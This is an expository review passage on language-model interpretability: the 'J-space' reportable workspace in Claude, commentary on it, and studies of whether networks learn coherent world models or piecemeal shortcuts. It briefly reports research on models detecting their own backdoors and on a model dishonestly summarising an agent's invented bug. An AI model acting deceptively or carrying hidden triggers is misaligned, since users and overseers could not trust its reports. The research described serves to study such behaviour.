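Claude still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish passage. The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length.

The two cases support different conclusions. "Spanish" was in the J-space during every language task but affected only some of them, so a concept can be available for report while the model does something else without using it. Numbers were absent from the J-space while Claude was just continuing the lines, so swapping them had no effect. Their absence is the important evidence, because the lens readily found number words in the same text once the question called for them. Whether such information is non-conscious therefore depends on the task. A line's length can be inaccessible while Claude is writing and become accessible when someone asks about it.

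In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words that Claude was already about to say. They then tested Claude on fourteen tasks. Even the strongest version of the removal barely affected its performance at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, classifying sentiment, or finding an answer in a supplied text. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia from memory fell below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

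Claude's performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when it could write out its steps. But the tasks on which performance held up mostly involve choosing among a few options or giving a phrase from a text, and damage may affect such tasks less anyway. The targeted swaps are better evidence, because they changed one concept and left the model able to do each task.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested borrowing further tests from research on people. In one, Claude read a passage that strongly implied a country, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country's J-lens vector from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but when Claude had to name a different one, it failed to avoid the implied country about five times as often.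 Another, preliminary experiment used sequences whose last word depended on the first. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

### Does recombination need the reportable part?

Much of Claude's structured knowledge, most clearly its grammar, seems to work without being reportable. Claude needs the J-space, the reportable part of its activations, mostly when it has to pass a piece of information to an operation that the current question specifies, as in a two-hop question. This flexible use of familiar knowledge seems to depend largely on the J-space.

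There are exceptions in both directions. The features for adding 6 and 9 are used in many contexts, but Claude doesn't report using them. Nobody has shown whether they depend on the J-space, and the poor results for number words make it hard to guess. Claude might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside its workspace in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words. Conversely, translation needed the J-space even though language models get plenty of practice at it.

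Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need it. But the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. The interesting claim would be that some independent feature of a task, such as how often it occurs in training, predicts whether the task needs the J-space.

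The other gap concerns binding, or which concept fills which role, because a J-lens readout is only a list of words. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether models use the J-space to assign roles. Interventions there had no effect on which concept filled which role, although control interventions showed that the method could detect an effect where one existed. In two of the three models, pushing along the same directions slightly changed what the model said about the roles. The model may therefore work out who did what elsewhere and use the J-space to help talk about it.

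This limits what the two-hop results can show about recombination. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes which concept goes into a fixed question, whereas turning "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" changes how the concepts are arranged. McCoy and colleagues could change such arrangements in GPT-OSS by editing the activations, so that model uses information about roles. A model can also say which animal did the chasing, so the information is reportable in the ordinary sense. It may stay outside the J-space until a question requires it, as the length of a line does, or it may be in a form that the lens cannot read. In another part of the external commentary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model's actual workspace might contain separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that something happens to, though no single token names either one.

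### Is the workspace real or a product of the lens?

The lens can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all. The lens also replaces everything the later layers do with one average, so it may miss information in the early layers. The model may therefore still be able to report a concept that is missing from the readout.

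Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found an example of this dependence on vocabulary when he and two colleagues repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These phrases appeared in the readout when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry. Steering the activations away from them made the model more likely to miss the pun. Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar representations that the lens cannot show because no single token matches them.

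Nanda reports in his commentary that the main findings held up in Qwen, but several effects were weaker. Swaps changed the model's reports only modestly. The tests with several languages and misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle term. Nanda attributes this to the facts being too easy. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a direction for capital cities, a model can go from champagne to Paris without two real steps. He doesn't think this explains the results in Claude, where the middle term took effect earlier than the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an independent tutorial, found the expected order in another open model, Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top word in layers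 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it in the next layer. This result comes from a single prompt, with no intervention.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the method itself, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, which summarises his argument, Hoel thinks that Gurnee and colleagues kept little of the original theory except what accompanies reportability anyway. He also points out that the older logit lens already captures much of the structure, and that the researchers decided after the fact which layers counted as the workspace.

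The first objection is a fair one against the experiments on report, since directions chosen for leading to words should change what a model says. It has less force against the other results, which could easily have turned out differently. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that an unspoken "spider" will determine the number of legs a model gives, or that a readout of "Spanish" will have no effect on writing Spanish. The other two objections challenge the name "workspace" more than the claim that information poised for report has a special role in reasoning.

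It is less certain whether that information forms a single system. The feedforward layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that did this most clearly, Claude reported a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%, while its next-word predictions changed at only 5% of positions.

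But Butlin and colleagues note that a method designed to find influential directions would find some even if those directions had little else in common. They consider the evidence strong for a privileged set of accessible representations, which they distinguish from a unified stream and from a full global workspace. In a unified stream, the current contents would help determine what enters next, but nobody yet knows how information gets into the J-space.

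Dehaene and Naccache are more impressed by the resemblance to the brain, and call the finding a landmark. They had initially objected that it lacked ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change that marks the entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by mixing the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions:

mixture = (1 − α) × (country B) + α × (country A)

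In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with α. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country as α changed, then switched abruptly to the other. The J-space begins to have content at roughly this depth, although the researchers measured the switch without the lens.

The comparison is weaker for capacity. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in Claude, but many of these are different words for the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain the human workspace, though successive layers and the model's own written output may partly make up for this.

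### Describing a habit learned from examples

Claude's account of addition was wrong, but models can sometimes describe their own behaviour correctly. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on examples of a particular habit. In one experiment, each example was a choice between options with different levels of risk, and the correct choice was always the risky one. No example mentioned risk-taking as a policy, but the trained models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. A model trained on examples of insecure code likewise described itself as writing insecure code.

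The models could also sometimes detect that they had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. But they could not normally name the trigger.

As with the unnamed city in *Connecting the Dots*, the models had put into words something that their training examples only implied. They could have done this without examining their own behaviour. If training strengthened a general direction for something like "risky", as Wang, Engels and colleagues found in similar experiments, that direction could influence both a model's choices and the words it uses about itself. This explanation would also fit the backdoor result, because a general direction would not specify the trigger. It would fit the addition case too, since the model's method matches no familiar description, while the school method appears in many texts.

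Gurnee and colleagues roughly reversed Betley's experiment by training Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would say and then measuring what it did. They interrupted it partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

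Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" now appeared more often in the J-space during the test, and removing their J-lens vectors raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing the vectors for such words undid only part of the improvement. The result supports a link between what a model is disposed to say and how it acts. Nanda considers it weak evidence for the workspace account in particular, because other theories of how language models work could have led to the same training.

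### Access and experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. The experiments on Claude concern access. Their implications for experience depend on how someone thinks access and experience are related.

Dehaene and Naccache hold that a state is conscious when its content is globally available in this way, and that consciousness involves nothing further. They think Claude has many of the features that would indicate some degree of consciousness, but they also stress how much it lacks, including a body and lasting memories of its conversations.

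Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has found in language models, but they remain highly uncertain whether these models have experiences. Theories such as the global workspace theory mostly explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people, so they can leave out conditions that every human brain meets. Such conditions might include having living cells or being connected to a body that needs regulating. If experience depends on a condition that language models don't meet, they could have access consciousness without any experience. Some philosophers think that people can have experiences they cannot report. If so, a lack of access would not rule out experience either.

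Models' own descriptions of experience do not settle whether this knowledge is conscious. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space content while Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, Claude still wrote fluently, but its style was flatter and more mechanical, with far fewer words for sensation and feeling. The same thing happened when Claude described another person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience, whether the experience is presented as Claude's or someone else's.

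## Does the network hold one coherent structure or many local shortcuts?

A trained network might use one model of its subject for everything, or it might do well with many partial solutions, each good for a narrow range of inputs. When researchers flip one disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, the moves it predicts usually change to match, which suggests a single model but does not prove it. Several studies describe networks that perform almost perfectly and still seem to rely on many partial solutions.

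### A street map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east", but no map. One network learned from the shortest routes, and another from random walks through the same streets.

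By the usual measures, both networks did extremely well. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. The shortest-route network found the true shortest path 97% of the time when given pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. A linear probe could read the current intersection from that network's activations in 91% of cases.

Making legal moves is a weak test, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would nearly always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full.

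They therefore tested whole continuations of a route, counting a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A taxi that goes north and then east can reach the same corner as one that goes east and then north. If both have the same destination, the same onward routes are legal, and the compression test checks whether the network allows the same routes for both. The distinction test takes taxis in different situations and checks whether the network allows the routes that are legal for only one of them. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

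| | shortest routes | random walks |
|---|---|---|
| compression score (maximum 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| distinction score (recall, maximum 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |
| valid routes, 50% chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by a network's routes. Starting with the real intersections, their algorithm added a real street wherever one fitted the routes and invented one only where none did. It allowed at most one street in each compass direction from an intersection and limited the streets' length. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether a sound map with occasional errors could have produced the same result, the researchers randomly mislabelled turns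 in correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The network behind this impossible map was trained on random walks and coped with detours very well, so a model can evidently contain absurd details and still be a good guide. The collapse of the shortest-route network is stronger evidence of shortcuts. Its training included no examples of what to do after a wrong turn and did not reward it for assigning even a 1% probability to a legal but pointless turn. That explains the failure, but it also supports much of the critics' case, since the network could predict routes well without learning a complete map.

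The same contrast appeared in Othello. Othello-GPT did badly on both tests when trained on championship games and well when trained on random legal games. Large language models of the time had gaps too. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on a compression test, which compared different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open.

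### Five laws of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would make the same advance. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

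Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. A network that already represents masses, positions and velocities should readily learn a simple function of them. The researchers trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets of such functions and compared the copies' predictions with those of a learner given the true quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

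They then trained the network to predict the strength of the force itself, and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not even mention distance. When the predictions came from a simple learner with access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

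Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because the search always returns a formula, and predictions that follow no simple law would probably produce a different odd one each time. The results do show that the network had not learned force in a form it could easily reuse.

Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly at filling in forces along an orbit from ten examples. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the law from the data, which is harder than stating it.

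The Othello results in the same study suggest that networks instead learn only as much about the board as they need to predict moves. When the researchers trained a network further to output the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. This partial knowledge still helped with another task. A transformer first trained to predict moves could then learn to identify which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

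### What the orbit network was missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed much of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The tokens' vectors started out random, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

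Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates supplied as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could use. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could explain:

| past positions available | force | shape of the ellipse |
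|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

A planet that has moved from position 10 to position 12 would next reach 14 if nothing pulled on it. If gravity contributes −1, it reaches 13. A network given only the first two positions has to compute the acceleration, the one missing quantity, to predict the third. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did.

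A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law and still have a different coherent structure. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the researcher to propose a structure first. But the reply's evidence comes from probes, without interventions, and all its orbits were around the same star, so there were no masses to infer. The reply also doesn't show that the original network had learned ellipses.

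### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of coherent and piecemeal internal structure. It studies two small networks that each draw a single picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input.

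A network that draws a skull evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. An algorithm randomly changed the networks that drew the chosen pictures and sometimes added neurons. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the usual training method. The two networks' pictures look identical.

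The difference appeared when the researchers varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. Two formulas for the brightness at horizontal position x show how this can happen:

one part: 2|x|

two parts: 2 max(0, x) + 2 max(0, −x)

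The two formulas agree for every x. Changing the 2 in the first formula to 3 gives a brightness of 3 at both x = 1 and x = −1. Changing only the first 2 in the second formula gives 3 at x = 1 but leaves 2 at x = −1. The second formula's original output was symmetric, but the formula defines each side separately.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, which is nearly the opposite of structured knowledge. Separate mechanisms handle what should be one idea (fractured), and mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another (entangled).

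The trained network might have had sensible parts that no single weight controlled. To test this, the researchers also changed many weights at once, along random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not. This makes it less likely that the trained network had such parts, although a random direction could easily miss a well-hidden one.

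The task is a bigger limitation. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing by storing the skull's symmetry once. The evolved network inherited symmetry from ancestors whose images looked nothing like a skull, and people had selected the images in each generation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this order of learning matters more than the algorithm. They cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it might develop a separate way of doing arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

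Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs of separate mechanisms in language models' outputs. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but it failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. So few trials are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-4 might have learned one general way to add, or it might just have covered more cases.

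### Learning the last digit last

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, and tracked when they learned each digit of the answer. Children learn to start with the units, because each column may carry into the next. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. Making them write the answer units first did not reverse this order and slowed their learning.

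This happens because the leading digit is the easiest to guess from partial information. Take the sum of two single digits, a + b, with b chosen at random. If a is 9, the tens digit of the answer is 1 for nine of the ten possible values of b. If a is 0, it is never 1. Knowing a therefore helps predict the tens digit, but not the units digit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 whatever a is. Once the network can predict the leading digit, including what the lower columns carry into it, it can pick up partial information about the next digit. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed near chance.

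The networks learned other tasks in different orders. In multiplication by a single digit, they learned from both ends of the answer towards the middle. In sorting, they learned to compare all the digit positions at roughly the same time, although later digits should matter only when the earlier ones are equal. This led to what the study calls mixing errors, in which the output contained new numbers made from pieces of the input numbers. The error rate was 6.6% when comparing two digit positions gave opposite answers about which number was larger, as in 6,589 and 6,682, and 3.6% when the answers agreed.

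The modular addition network memorised its examples first and still ended up with a clean general method, so an odd learning order doesn't prove that the finished mechanism is piecemeal. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the inside of their networks, and they leave open whether this way of learning produces fractured representations. The mixing errors are better evidence of a piecemeal mechanism, because a network that kept each number whole would not make them.

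### Two accounts of how language models add

Arithmetic is a good test of the wider dispute because two teams studied some of the same language models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that a model needs only about 200 feedforward neurons in each of its middle and late layers to answer problems such as 226 − 68. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely answers. Together, many such neurons can single out one number. Suppose one neuron favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 all fit the first two patterns, but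 only 158 fits the third.

The researchers could classify 91% of the important neurons by rules of this sort. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on others. They describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising answers and following an algorithm. In Pythia, it developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the model used a different method earlier.

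Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more orderly. They propose that a model represents a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first entry gives a straight line, and each T adds a circle. For example, the T = 10 circle gives the last digit, and the T = 100 circle gives the rough size of a number below 100. The fitted matrix C maps these nine numbers to the model's activations. The model adds by rotating the circles, much as the modular addition network does.

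They tested the formula by patching. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the right one, which raised the score for the right answer by 7.2. Inserting the model's own vector for the right number raised it by 8.3, and a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

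For addition, the two accounts largely describe the same neurons at different levels. The wave

cos(2π(n − 8)/10)

is highest whenever n ends in 8. One team would call a neuron that follows it a heuristic for answers ending in 8, and the other would say that it reads the circle with T = 10. A wave with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a slow wave with T = 100 picks out a broad range. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons as mixtures of such waves, and kept about 75% of the performance that the real neurons gave.

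But the accounts disagree about whether the model computes the sum once, as a quantity that many later neurons use, or each neuron detects its own pattern in the two inputs. Patching supports a shared quantity. At some layers, the nine-number helix for the sum captured the useful information at the last position better than a general 27-dimensional summary. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find exactly how the model turns the two inputs' helices into the helix for their sum, and a single general procedure would have to be in that step.

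The helix also has a narrower scope. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of the explanation. They studied all four arithmetic operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one. The helix did worse than the general summary on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and simple equations. GPT-J also seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones.

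The models also make mistakes when they add. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the sums of two numbers below 100 right, but GPT-J got only 80.5%. An exact clock would not fail on one sum in five. GPT-J might have the structure in a noisy form, as language models seem to have with tensor product codes. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B was wrong, the relevant neurons were present but on average supported the right answer slightly less strongly than when it was right. This would fit either a noisy general method or a collection of imperfect rules.

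A network can also have a shared code and still compute piecemeal. According to work that Kumar and colleagues cite, Othello-GPT computes the state of the board with many narrow rules. One rule applies only when a player has just moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

### Larger models and unfamiliar inputs

If networks are mostly collections of shortcuts, larger models should cover more cases without connecting them. Mistakes would disappear from common problems but remain where training examples are scarce. Kumar and colleagues expect the worst failures at the frontiers of knowledge, where little text exists. If networks instead tend to develop shared structure, more varied training should make one general mechanism more efficient than many special ones. Related mistakes would disappear together, even in cases that the training data never covered.

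Some evidence from 2026 suggests that size alone does not help. Zhao and colleagues found the same order of learning for addition when they enlarged their network about tenfold, to 100 million parameters, and when they further trained Pythia-1B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Training on written intermediate steps did not restore the school order either.

Zhao and colleagues also gave ten open language models word problems, such as one about a man selling DVDs, and made the problems longer by adding as many as six more groups of customers. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew, often because they left out a number or counted it twice. These mistakes resemble the mixing errors, but a model with a fully general way to add could also lose track of a long list. The researchers do not claim that the mechanism is the same.

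Liu and colleagues found that the design of the input mattered more than the size of the vectors. In small networks trained on simple waves, the quality of the internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where R² is the share of the variation in position that a linear readout explains, V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Vectors with more than about eight entries brought little further improvement. A larger model with the same bins might fail just as the orbit network did, while a small one with better inputs succeeds.

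The tensor product codes in GPT-OSS 20B are evidence for coherent structure rather than local shortcuts. Systematic structure also occurs outside toy networks, at least on simple tasks.

Liu and colleagues expect the network that computes forces to do better than the one that fits ellipses on inputs far from training, though they did not test this. If something knocked a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its last 100 positions would be wrong for a long time, but the force-computing network would need only two positions after the collision to apply Newton's laws again. On ordinary orbits, the ellipse-fitting network, which has the longer memory, predicted more accurately, so training on those orbits alone would favour the structure that they expect to generalise less well.
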